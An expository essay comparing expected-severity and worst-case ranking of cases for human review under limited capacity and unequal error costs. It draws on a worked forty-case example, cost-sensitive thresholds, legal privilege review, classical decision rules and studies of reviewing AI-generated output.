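# Ranking cases for review by worst-case or by expected severity when errors have unequal costs

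## Two ways to rank cases for review

Review prioritisation means deciding which cases people check first when they cannot check all of them. The cases may be patients in a waiting room, suspicious bank transactions, posts on a social network or code written by an AI system. Only some are harmful, and nobody can be sure which until a person has looked. Reviewers can order the cases by either of two rules, which can produce nearly opposite rankings. Under the first, they start with the cases they expect to do the most harm on average, weighing each possible harm by its probability. Under the second, they start with the cases that could do the most harm in the worst case, however unlikely that is.

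A *review queue* is the list of cases waiting for a person to check, in the order they will be checked. *Review capacity* is the number of cases, or hours of checking, that reviewers can manage in a given period. The order determines how long each case waits and, when capacity is too small to cover every case, which cases nobody checks. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, describe this for AI assistants that produce more answers than people can read, where a wrong answer ranked below the cutoff goes out to the user unchecked.

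### Where cases outnumber reviewers

NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added details such as severity scores to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since April 2026, they have prioritized entries that meet set criteria and marked the rest "lowest priority". NIST acknowledges that the criteria may not catch every potentially high-impact flaw.

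The review of AI-written code has the same problem because writing a change with an AI tool now takes much less effort than checking it. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that open proposals for code changes to the open-source project Apache DataFusion rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted twelve in under three hours. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that Kerner (2026) reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, which may have skewed the exact share.

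Organisations differ in how explicitly they set the order of review. Meta's reviewers once spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, which the company says meant too much time on mild or clearly harmless material. Meta now considers how severe a post is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes the resulting score as a kind of *review value*, the expected harm that a check prevents per unit of review time. The volunteer moderators in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of the discussion site Reddit, work more loosely. Some review the oldest cases first but move severe ones ahead, while others start with whatever is quick or obvious.

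### Two errors and two measures of severity

Whoever sorts or reviews cases can make two kinds of error. A *missed case* (a "false negative" in statistics) is a harmful case that nobody reviewed, or that a reviewer passed as harmless. A *false alarm* (a "false positive") is a harmless case that someone treated as harmful. When one error is worse than the other, the decision has *asymmetric error costs*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a possible defect in an aircraft engine. Delaying the flight and then finding the engine sound is a nuisance, but flying with an engine that fails is far worse. Few people would dispute the priority there, but people do disagree in other fields, for instance over how much evidence a regulator should need before acting against a chemical.

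"Severity" is ambiguous in this setting. Meta, for example, explains it as how likely content is to lead to harm, which combines the size of a harm with its probability. The two ranking rules require separating them. *Expected severity* is the sum, over a case's possible outcomes, of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Many disciplines use "risk" in exactly this sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a study of reactor safety in the 1970s. *Worst-case severity* is the harm of the worst outcome a case could have, whatever its probability.

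Worst-case severity is hard to use literally, because one can imagine almost any case ending in catastrophe. The British government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) therefore uses a *reasonable worst case*, which is the worst outcome that assessors judge plausible after setting aside extreme or far-fetched versions. It is not a forecast, and the assessors estimate its likelihood in a separate step. However, they have already made a judgement about probability by deciding which outcomes are too far-fetched to count. Other measures lie between the average and the extreme, such as the *tail average*, which is the average harm over a fixed worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

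### Forty cases and twenty reviews

In an invented example where the two rankings disagree, forty cases await review, ten of each of four types. Each case causes either the loss listed for its type or no loss, independently of the others. The loss could be measured in money or days of illness without changing the arithmetic.

| Type | Chance of loss | Size of loss (worst-case severity) | Expected severity of one case | Expected loss from ten cases |
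|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1,000 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 100 |
| B | 50% | 60 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 300 |
| C | 90% | 20 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 180 |
| D | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 | 10 |

If nobody reviews anything, the expected loss is 100 + 300 + 180 + 10 = 590. Ranking by expected severity gives the order B, C, A, D. Ranking by worst-case severity moves type D from last to first, giving D, A, B, C.

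Now suppose that reviewers have time for twenty cases, and that every review takes equally long, finds and completely prevents any harm, and never raises a false alarm.

Under the expected order, the reviewers check all of B and C. They prevent 300 + 180 = 480 of the 590 units and leave 110 from the unchecked A and D cases, which are also the ones that can cause a very large loss. The chance that none of the ten A cases goes wrong is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9044. For the ten D cases it is 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.9990. Multiplying the two gives about 0.9035, so there is a 9.7% chance of at least one loss of 1,000 or more.

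Under the worst-case order, the reviewers check all of D and all of A. They prevent 10 + 100 = 110 units and leave 480. In exchange, they rule out any loss of 1,000 or more. The largest single loss still possible is 60, and even if all twenty unchecked cases went wrong, the total would be (10 × 60) + (10 × 20) = 800.

If the same forty cases arrived a hundred times, the expected order would lead to no loss in about ninety batches and a loss of 1,000 or more in each of the other ten or so. The total over the hundred batches would average 11,000. The worst-case order would avoid these large losses, but on average five B cases and nine C cases would go wrong in every batch, for a total of about 48,000, more than four times as much. An organisation that a single loss of 1,000 would bankrupt might sensibly accept the higher total, but one that could absorb such a loss seems to have little reason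 to.

Almost all of the 9.7% comes from type A. The D cases take up half of the reviews under the worst-case order but account for only about 0.1 percentage points of the danger, so a mixed order can do well with the same twenty reviews.

### Unequal costs, uncertain outcomes and scarce reviewers

Three things separately affect how cases should be ranked for review: how much more harm one kind of error does than the other, how uncertain the outcomes are, and how scarce review is. People often defend worst-case ranking by pointing out that a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm. That may well be true, but it addresses only the first of the three.

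*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on sorting security alerts, assumes for illustration that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being a real attack, dismissing it has an expected cost of 10p and escalating it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/11, or about 9.1%, so an analyst should escalate any alert with a higher probability than that. A higher cost ratio lowers the threshold, so the analyst goes further down the list, but the order of the alerts stays the same. Likewise, multiplying every loss in the forty cases by ten leaves both orders unchanged. Unequal error costs alone therefore don't justify the worst-case order. Justifying it takes a further assumption, for example that the cost of a harm grows faster than its size.

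Probabilities and costs are also easy to confuse when only the decisions are visible. Two doctors can agree on how likely an emergency is and still disagree about sending the patient to hospital, because they weigh the two errors differently. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate probabilities from costs in AI systems. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation, then used both answers to work out the cost ratio the model was in effect applying. They started from an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only about 48% of emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital.

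Given one emergency and one non-emergency, the models that Yamin and colleagues tested assigned the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. Much of the failure therefore seems to have come from how the errors were weighted rather than from poor medical knowledge. The weighting probably doesn't explain all of it, since the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, and the researchers could not rerun the service itself. They do not propose one correct ratio, and a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably choose different ones.

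Decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. Ranking the forty cases is a decision under risk because the example stipulates the probabilities. Real reviewers would have to estimate them, and type D would be the hardest, because they should expect to find only one loss among ten thousand past cases of that type. If the true chance were 0.3% instead of 0.01%, D's expected severity would be 30, level with B at the top of the expected order. B's probability is already 50%, so it can at most double. An error in D's probability would not change the worst-case order, but that order depends on D's severity of 10,000, which may be just as much of a guess.

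The choice between the two rules matters only when reviews are scarce. With forty reviews, reviewers check every case under either rule. With thirty, the expected order also covers type A, prevents 580 of the 590 units and cuts the chance of a loss of 1,000 or more from 9.7% to 0.1%, while the worst-case order prevents 410 units. Going from twenty reviews to thirty would therefore remove most of the danger that makes the expected order look reckless.

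When review capacity is limited, the position of each case relative to the others is what matters. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) make this point in *A new perspective on classification*, using the example of bank staff who can investigate only a few transactions a day and have little use for precise estimates for the transactions they will never reach. But a good ranking can't fully make up for limited capacity. In the test that Park and colleagues built, 360 of 720 answers were wrong and reviewers could check 144, so even a perfect ranking would have left 60% of the wrong answers unchecked.

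An organisation in this position can improve its predictions or check more cases. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compared these options for public agencies looking for the people in greatest need. In their model, if predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and the agency can screen no more people than there are in the group it is looking for, a small increase in screening capacity helps at least as much as an equally small gain in predictive accuracy, before accounting for the cost of each. They also assume that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm, which is reasonable for offers of support but less so for measures such as freezing bank accounts.

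Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, put costs, uncertainty and scarcity into a single rule for people who review AI drafts. The reviewer estimates the probability that a draft contains an error and checks the draft only if that probability exceeds

threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error).

The formula accounts for uncertainty through the reviewer's estimate, for the cost of errors through the last term, and for scarcity through the cost of reviewer time, which rises with congestion because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one worked example, risky drafts become more common and the queue fills up. The threshold for checking a draft rises from about 11% to about 33%, even though the cost of an escaped error and the reviewers' skill stay the same. A draft with a 20% chance of error would therefore be checked in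 the quieter period but not in the busy one.

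## Ranking by expected loss prevented

The expected order for the forty cases relied on the simplifying assumptions that every review took equally long and removed the whole harm. In practice, some reviews take far longer than others, and some uncover a problem that the reviewer can do little about. Adjusting expected severity for both factors gives the review value, which reviewers should rank by if they want to prevent as much expected harm as they can in the time they have.

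### From expected severity to review value

Suppose that a case is harmful with probability p and would then cause a loss L. If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is p × L. A review helps only if the reviewer notices the harm and can still prevent it. Call the chance of that e. A review then prevents p × L × e on average, and it takes t units of time that could have gone to other cases, so

review value = (p × L × e) ÷ t.

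In the forty cases, e and t were both 1, so the review values equaled the expected severities: 30 for a B case, 18 for C, 10 for A and 1 for D. If a B case takes three times as long as any other, its review value drops to 30 ÷ 3 = 10, which is below C's and equal to A's. In twenty units of time, reviewers who began with B would finish six B cases and two C cases and prevent 216 units of loss, while reviewers who began with C and then moved to A would prevent 280.

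The chance of correction has a similar effect. If all reviews took equally long but reviewers could prevent the harm in only half of the harmful B cases, B would score 15 and C would again come first. A case that nobody can correct scores zero, no matter how likely or severe the harm is.

Dividing by time makes sense because an hour spent on one case can't be spent on another. If a reviewer is working on cases worth 10 per hour while cases worth 18 per hour are waiting, moving an hour to the waiting cases prevents 8 more units of loss. Once reviewers work down the list in order of review value, they can't prevent more loss by moving time between cases.

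### Reviews that cannot be split

That argument assumes that reviewers can shift time between cases in small amounts. Often they can't, because half an audit may prevent no loss. Suppose a team has ten hours left and three cases. Reviewing the first takes six hours and prevents 66 units of loss, or 11 per hour. Each of the other two takes five hours and prevents 50 units, or 10 per hour. Sorting by review value puts the six-hour case first, which leaves too little time for either of the others, so the team prevents 66 units. Reviewing the other two instead would have prevented 100.

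Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Park and colleagues, who use the same formula for review value, therefore call sorting by it a heuristic when reviews differ in length. The sorted list can prevent less loss than the best possible selection, but the shortfall is never more than the value of the first case that did not fit. A team that does hundreds of short reviews a week can ignore this shortfall, but a team with time for only three long audits should compare the possible combinations directly, which is easy with so few.

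Some reviews can be split into parts. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, the first five minutes of checking catch 63% of the errors and the next five only another 23%. The second half of one review may therefore be worth less than the first half of another, so reviewers can do better by ranking the halves separately.

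### When a case is worth reviewing at all

An order does not settle where to stop. If a review costs c, in the same units as the loss, it pays for itself when p × L × e is greater than c, that is, when

p > c ÷ (e × L).

Bartolucci and Vivo apply this threshold to AI drafts. Its usual source in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which starts from the more general principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that action would be wrong in the most probable situation. Ling and Sheng (2008) derive the general threshold F ÷ (F + M) in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed case. The 1/11 threshold for security alerts is one instance of this formula.

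Elkan also gives an example in which a bank must decide whether to approve a card transaction, and the costs depend on the transaction's size. In his illustrative figures, refusing a fraudulent transaction gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, but a $1,000 transaction once it passes about 4%, so refusing a large payment can be rational even when it is almost certainly legitimate.

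The same thing happens to the forty cases if each review costs 5 and again prevents all harm.

| Type | Loss | Probability above which review pays | Actual probability | Expected gain from a review, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| B | 60 | 8.3% | 50% | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| C | 20 | 25% | 90% | 18 − 5 = 13 |
| D | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 1 − 5 = −4 |

Types A, B and C merit review and D does not. D has the lowest threshold, 500 times lower than C's, but its actual probability is only a fifth of its own threshold. Reviewing all ten D cases would cost 50 and prevent an expected loss of 10. Review would be justified only if the possible loss exceeded 50,000 or the probability exceeded 0.05%.

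The probability threshold for review falls in inverse proportion to the loss, but it stays above zero as long as the loss is finite and a review uses some resources. Probability therefore matters even for the most serious cases.

### Privileged documents in lawsuits

Lawyers face this decision on a large scale. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones, such as confidential correspondence with its lawyers. Handing over a privileged document by mistake can be expensive, and so can paying lawyers to read everything. In *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani propose letting a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, make a provisional decision on each document. Lawyers then read the documents in descending order of the expected cost of a mistake, stopping when that cost falls below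 the cost of reading the next document, which the paper puts at $5.

The inputs can be estimated, though only roughly. If disclosing one privileged document carries a 2% chance of a $100,000 settlement, the expected cost of that mistake is $2,000. Ignoring the opposite mistake of withholding too much, a $5 review is worth its cost when the chance of wrongful disclosure exceeds 0.25%. To estimate the error probabilities, Oard and colleagues suggest that lawyers check a small sample of the classifier's decisions at high, medium and low confidence and use the error rates they find.

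They also recommend reading a little further down the list than the calculation implies, to allow for whatever it left out. They follow the example of James Webb, the head of NASA, who told President Kennedy that the Apollo programme would cost $20 billion when his engineers had estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. This caution changes only the stopping point and keeps the cases ranked by expected loss.

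Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur simulated a fuller version of the method in *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (2018). No public collection had labels for both relevance and privilege, so they used about 199,000 Reuters news stories, with 120 pairs of news topics standing in for the two labels. Two lawyers and a technical expert each supplied a set of costs based on a real case.

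Under the first expert's costs, the method's median total was $73,000, counting both reviewers' pay and the remaining mistakes. Lawyers never read more than about 10% of the documents for relevance or 4% for privilege. Using the classifier alone cost 29% more, and having lawyers read every document cost 235% more. The advantage over the classifier alone shrank to 2% under the second expert's costs, and under the third's there was none, because the method selected no documents for review.

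The third result shows that a severe possible error is a poor reason for review when there is a cheap way to avoid it without one. The expert in that case put the cost of disclosing a privileged document at $1,000, the highest figure of the three, but the cost of wrongly listing a document as privileged at only $1. The classifier could avoid the expensive error by listing every doubtful document, so no review could save more than $1, which was the price of the cheapest review.

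These simulations assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Under the first set of costs, the other ranking methods had total costs up to 52% higher than the new one, but they were also at a disadvantage. They ignored the costs of errors in both classification and ranking, and they had to use a number of reviews chosen to suit the new method. The comparison with the unaided classifier is fairer because both used the same cost-weighted decisions. In that comparison, the gain ranged from zero to 29%.

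### A fixed number of reviews

The lawyers in these examples could buy every review that was worth its price, but many teams can't. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that a team limited to k reviews should review the k cases with the largest expected savings, leaving out any where the saving is zero or negative. The expected saving for a case is the expected cost of leaving the automatic decision alone minus the expected cost of a review, including any mistakes the reviewer might make.

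The proof uses the fact that reviewing a case changes the total cost by that case's own saving, whichever other cases the team reviews. The best set of k cases is therefore the k cases with the largest savings. A team that gains capacity can continue down the same list, and each further review saves no more than the one before it. The rule limits the number of reviews rather than the hours spent on them, so it avoids the knapsack problem by treating all reviews as equally long.

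Yu and colleagues tried this approach on forecasts of whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon on a given day. They assumed that the loss from a missed warm day is 100 times that of a review, and the loss from a false alarm three times. If a prediction of a safe day is wrong, the error is a miss, so with a perfect reviewer, checking is worthwhile when the probability of error is above 1/100, or 1%. If a prediction of a warm day is wrong, the error is a false alarm, and the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%. A 10% chance of error therefore justifies reviewing a prediction of a safe day but not one of a warm day.

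They then compared their own estimator of the chance of error, which combined six groups of signals, with C. K. Chow's 1970 rule, which relies on the classifier's own confidence. Their estimator was slightly better at ranking wrong forecasts above right ones, scoring 0.889 against 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for Chow's rule, and its loss was higher, at 0.567 review units a day against 0.416.

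A likely reason is the 1% threshold. Applying it requires distinguishing a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, and the estimator had only 1,195 past forecasts to learn from, about 8% of them wrong. Ranking cases well is evidently not enough if the estimated probabilities are inaccurate near the threshold. The result may not hold for other systems, because across thirteen classifiers the new estimator led to lower losses than Chow's rule with six and higher losses with seven.

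### Reviewers who make mistakes

Human reviewers overlook errors and sometimes introduce new ones. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, builds this into the threshold for figures that software reads off invoices and bank statements. Let p be the probability that a figure is wrong before review and r the probability that it is wrong afterwards. Accepting the figure has an expected cost of p × L, and reviewing it has an expected cost of c + r × L. Review is the cheaper option only when

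p > r + c ÷ L.

Lonkar writes the same condition as q < 1 − r − c ÷ L, where q is the probability that the figure is correct. If an error costs $1,000, a review costs $5 and 1% of figures are still wrong after review, a figure is worth reviewing when its probability of error is above 1.5%. With perfect reviewers, the threshold would be 0.5%.

As the loss L grows, c ÷ L shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. Suppose reviewers leave one case in a thousand wrong. A type D case has only a one in ten thousand chance of going wrong without review, so reviewing it would raise the expected loss tenfold, even if the review were free and however large L is.

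That conclusion depends on what reviewers can do. A reviewer who can miss errors but not create them cannot make a case more likely to be wrong, so r is at most p. Review does harm only where the reviewer can change something that was right, for instance by mistyping a correct amount or rejecting a sound payment. Lonkar's paper is purely theoretical and does not measure how often that happens.

Review raises overall forecast accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the classifier on the cases they see, which in Yu and colleagues' test meant more than 93.05% of the time. When they simulated fallible reviewers, those who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

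However, accuracy counts all errors equally, even though some cost more than others. Reviewers who were right only 70% of the time still cut the daily cost from about 2.6 review units for the unreviewed classifier to 1.56, because they caught some of the expensive misses. Lowering the probability at which the classifier declared a warm day reduced the cost even more, to about 0.60, without any reviewers. As with the third lawyer's documents, making the automatic decision more cautious was the least costly way to handle severe errors.

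### Repairable errors and severe errors

The chance that a review corrects the harm gets less attention than probability or severity, but it can change the ranking considerably. For a test of 720 AI answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, Park and colleagues planted five kinds of error. They weighted each kind for severity, from 1 to 3, and for how easily someone could repair it from the available evidence, from 0.09 to 1. A wrong figure scored 1 on both, while a wrong conclusion scored 3 for severity but only 0.20 for repairability. Multiplying the weights gives 1.00 for the figure and 0.60 for the conclusion, so at equal probability the wrong figure ranks higher, although it is a third as severe.

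With capacity to review 20% of the answers, ranking by probability of error alone left 0.605 of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by review value left 0.600, the lowest share possible with that capacity. The two rankings caught almost the same share of errors, but ranking by review value gave reviewers about 102 answers that the benchmark's rules counted as repairable, compared with about 43 when ranking by probability. The share of wrong answers still exposed after repair fell from 0.881 to 0.716.

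Severity-weighted exposure, by contrast, rose from 0.549 to 0.668. In a breakdown of one run, the review-value queue covered 93% of the wrong figures but missed 62.5% of the wrong conclusions and every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. The formula should rank the missed errors low if reviewing them would achieve little.

It is not clear that it would. The benchmark counts an error as dealt with only if a fixed rule can restore the correct answer from the source data. A human reviewer who sees that a conclusion is wrong but can't work out the right one can still withhold the answer or pass it to an expert, and the benchmark doesn't count that. The severity-weighted measure has the opposite bias, because it treats every reviewed error as removed, even if nobody could fix it. The neglect of severe errors is probably a real drawback of this ranking for an organisation whose reviewers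 can block an answer, but it may not be for one whose reviewers can only edit.

The weights were also chosen rather than measured on real reviewers, and the kind of error planted affects both an answer's rank and its chance of counting as repairable. Review value still did better on exposure after repair in 84.3% of trials when the weights were shifted at random by up to 0.3. Raising both components of every repairability weight by 0.2 eliminated the advantage, with 0.888 exposed against 0.881. Rewording the answers to remove telltale phrases cut the original advantage by about half. The test shows that the choice of ranking can matter even when detection is equally good, but the size of the gain is specific to this benchmark.

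### Probabilities, scales and sums

Park and colleagues list three conditions for interpreting review value as expected harm prevented: the probabilities must be calibrated, the weights must be meaningful as quantities, and the losses must be additive.

Probabilities are calibrated if, among cases given a 10% chance of harm, about one in ten turns out harmful. Calibration matters more when losses differ, because the order then depends on the probabilities' values and not only on which cases are likelier. If every case had the same loss, any score that put the likelier cases first would rank them correctly, and a team could find its cutoff by trial and error on past cases, as Ling and Sheng describe. Suppose a badly calibrated program reports the square of each true probability in the forty cases. It still ranks the types correctly by likelihood, but B now scores 0.25 × 60 = 15 and C scores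 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, so C wrongly ranks above B. Type A's score falls from 10 to 0.1, too low to justify a review that costs 5.

Lijo tested how being told the wrong error rate affects AI reviewers, which could check nine figures in each AI-written brief against company filings. In the comparison condition, where they were told the true error rate, they let no wrong figures through. When told a rate ten times too low, they checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. In Lijo's theoretical model, underestimating the error rate is worse than overestimating it. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, an estimate ten times too low wastes up to 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors, while an estimate ten times too high wastes about seven. This supports leaning towards higher estimates when the evidence is thin, but not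 treating every harm as certain.

The evidence is weakest for rare harms. Lonkar calculates that about 2,995 independent cases without an error are needed to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. The same calculation gives roughly 30,000 cases for type D's rate of 0.01%.

Harms also need a common scale. Labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" put harms in order, but multiplying severity by probability requires knowing how many low harms equal a high one. In the test of AI answers, wrong conclusions had a severity weight of 3. With a weight above 5, they would have ranked ahead of equally probable wrong figures.

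Even costs in money can mislead if they are measured from different baselines. Elkan found this in a widely used dataset on bank loans, which assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to the two correct decisions. The 5 is money the bank lost, whereas the 1 is profit it never earned. The bank loses 4 if it has one customer for each of these four outcomes and gains 4 if all four customers borrow and repay, a difference of 8. Under the dataset's costs, the difference is only 6.

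Finally, the sum counts ten losses of 100 as equal to one loss of 1,000, which not every organisation would accept. It also leaves out any harm that builds up while a case waits for review.

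## Ranking by the worst outcome

Reviewers need a probability for each case to calculate review value, and they usually know least about the probabilities of the rarest harms. They can sort cases by worst-case severity without any probabilities. The reasoning behind this method dates from around 1950, when statisticians and economists were looking for ways to make decisions when the odds were unknown.

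### Three rules for decisions without odds

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considers an experimenter who has to act without knowing which of several probability distributions describes the world. For each decision rule, the experimenter calculates the expected loss under every distribution, including the cost of gathering evidence. The experimenter then picks the rule whose largest expected loss is smallest. Decision theorists call this criterion minimax when they count losses and maximin when they count gains. Wald thought it reasonable when nobody knows how probable the distributions are. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, recounts that Wald compared the situation to a game against Nature and thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wished to do harm, although it has no such wish.

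*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) instead applies the rule to the difference between what a person gets and the best they could have got had they known the facts. Most writers now call this difference regret, though Savage found the word too emotional. Under minimax regret, a person chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Savage explains the change with a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. To limit the loss to 1, someone who minimises the largest outright loss buys a new ladder, however many tests suggest that the old one is sound. Savage considers this absurd. The regret is 2 for discarding a sound ladder and 9 for using a defective one. If a free test is right 95% of the time, following it has an expected regret of at most 0.05 × 9 =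 0.45, against 2 for always buying a new ladder, so someone who minimises regret follows the test. Switching to regret may not fully solve the problem, because *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) gives an example in which the same excessive pessimism affects the regret rule but not the original one.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes. The decision-maker picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives each option the score

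w × best outcome + (1 − w) × worst outcome.

With w at 0, the rule is the same as maximin. Higher values make it more optimistic.

### One review and four cases

Suppose one case of each of the four types from the earlier example is waiting. Reviewers have time for only one, and they know the possible losses but not the probabilities. Any combination of the cases could turn out to be harmful.

| Case reviewed | Largest total loss still possible | Largest regret |
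|---|---|---|
| A | 60 + 20 + 10,000 = 10,080 | 10,000 |
| B | 1,000 + 20 + 10,000 = 11,020 | 10,000 |
| C | 1,000 + 60 + 10,000 = 11,060 | 10,000 |
| D | 1,000 + 60 + 20 = 1,080 | 1,000 |

A reviewer who checks A, B or C will regret it most if only D is harmful, because checking D would have saved 10,000. A reviewer who checks D will regret it most if only A is harmful. Both rules therefore put D first, whereas ranking by expected severity puts B first.

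Hurwicz's rule also leads to D. Whichever case the reviewer checks, the best outcome is no loss, so the options differ only in their worst outcomes, and any weight on those favours D. The same will happen in most review queues, since nearly every case might turn out harmless, and the compromise therefore offers reviewers very little beyond ranking by the worst outcome.

*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists these three rules along with an older one, usually credited to Laplace, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Laplace's rule is not pessimistic, but it again ranks D first. It gives each of the four cases a 50% chance of harm, so the average losses are 5,000 for D, 500 for A, 30 for B and 10 for C. D seems to rank first more because the probabilities are left out than because of any special concern for the worst case, since only its low probability had kept it lower in the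 ranking.

### What each rule discards

Maximin ignores all probabilities and every outcome except the worst. In the example, each choice does worst when all four cases are harmful, which would happen about once in 2.2 million times by the probabilities given earlier. Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, but it compares each choice's result with the best result any available choice would have achieved. Adding a new option can therefore change the choice among the old ones, which Giocoli notes that critics found paradoxical.

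Hurwicz's rule ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Hurwicz showed that this follows from assumptions that look harmless. One is that it doesn't matter which scenario brings which harm. Another is that two scenarios can count as one if each of the cases being compared does the same harm in both. Suppose one case does harm of 0, 100 and 100 in three scenarios, and another does 100, 0 and 0. Merging the last two scenarios leaves 0 and 100 for the first case and 100 and 0 for the second, so by the first assumption the two cases must rank equally. A case that does harm in two scenarios is then no worse than a case that does harm in one, and a case with harms of 0, 50 and 100 must rank equally with both. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a reason to weight the scenarios differently, and probabilities are the obvious candidate.

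A list sorted by worst-case severity discards more information than Wald's or Savage's rule, because those rules compare actions while the list compares cases. If reviewers could do nothing to prevent the harm from D, both rules would lead reviewers to A first, but the list would still have D at the top.

Wald's rule is also milder than the list because its worst case is the least favourable set of probabilities rather than the most harmful outcome. If reviewers know all the probabilities, there is only one set, so the rule puts B first, as expected severity does. If they know the probabilities for A, B and C but only an upper limit for D, the rule puts D first only when that limit is above 0.3%, thirty times D's probability in the example, because D's expected severity could then exceed B's.

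### When probabilities are unknown or disputed

Savage believed that people can assign probabilities to almost anything, but he defended minimax regret for some practical decisions because those probabilities are often vague. If one action can't lead to more than a small regret, and the alternatives could lead to a much larger one in circumstances that aren't far-fetched, a person may reasonably take the safe action without first settling the probabilities.

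Type A fits this description better than type D. If the choice is only between A and B, checking A limits the regret to 60, while checking B leaves a 1% chance that A goes wrong and the regret is 1,000. Checking D still allows a regret of 1,000, and the danger it removes has a one in ten thousand chance of occurring, which many people would call nearly incredible.

Savage also adapted the rule for groups, such as juries, whose members agree on the values at stake but not on the probabilities. Each member works out how far each action falls short of the one they think best, and the group takes the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose one reviewer puts D's chance of harm at 0.01% and a colleague puts it at 1%, so D's expected severity is 1 for the first and 100 for the second. Both agree that B's is 30. Checking D falls 29 short by the first reviewer's estimates, and checking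 B falls 70 short by the colleague's, so they should check D. If the colleague put D's chance of harm at 0.5%, checking B would fall only 20 short, and they should check B.

Disagreement about probabilities can thus justify reviewing a rare case even if no one ignores them. But Savage admitted that the rule is undemocratic, since a lone dissenter counts as much as everyone else together. He also admitted that members might lie about their estimates to get their way, and a reviewer who wants D checked has an incentive to exaggerate.

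The probabilities may also be wrong in the cases that matter most. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, give an example of two classifiers that both rank one negative case above a positive one. One puts the negative case's probability of being positive at 0.7 and the other puts it at 0.8. The second error is more confident, but both classifiers score 0.75 on both accuracy and a standard measure of ranking. In a review queue, the dangerous version of this error is a harmful case that the software confidently rates as safe. That case falls to the bottom of an expected-severity list, and the usual tests may not detect the error. A worst-case list would keep the case near the top, provided someone has judged its possible harm correctly.

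That is an advantage, but a rule can imply probabilities without stating them. Wald showed that, under general conditions, the minimax choice is also the best choice for someone who believes the least favourable probabilities. Savage's version allows people to choose at random, and in the example above it would have reviewers check D 10 times in 11 and A the other time. This suits someone who is sure that exactly one of A and D will go wrong and gives D a 1 in 11 chance of being the one, about 900 times its chance in the example. Reviewers who would reject that estimate from a colleague have reason to be wary of a rule that has the same effect.

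### A negligible chance that decides everything

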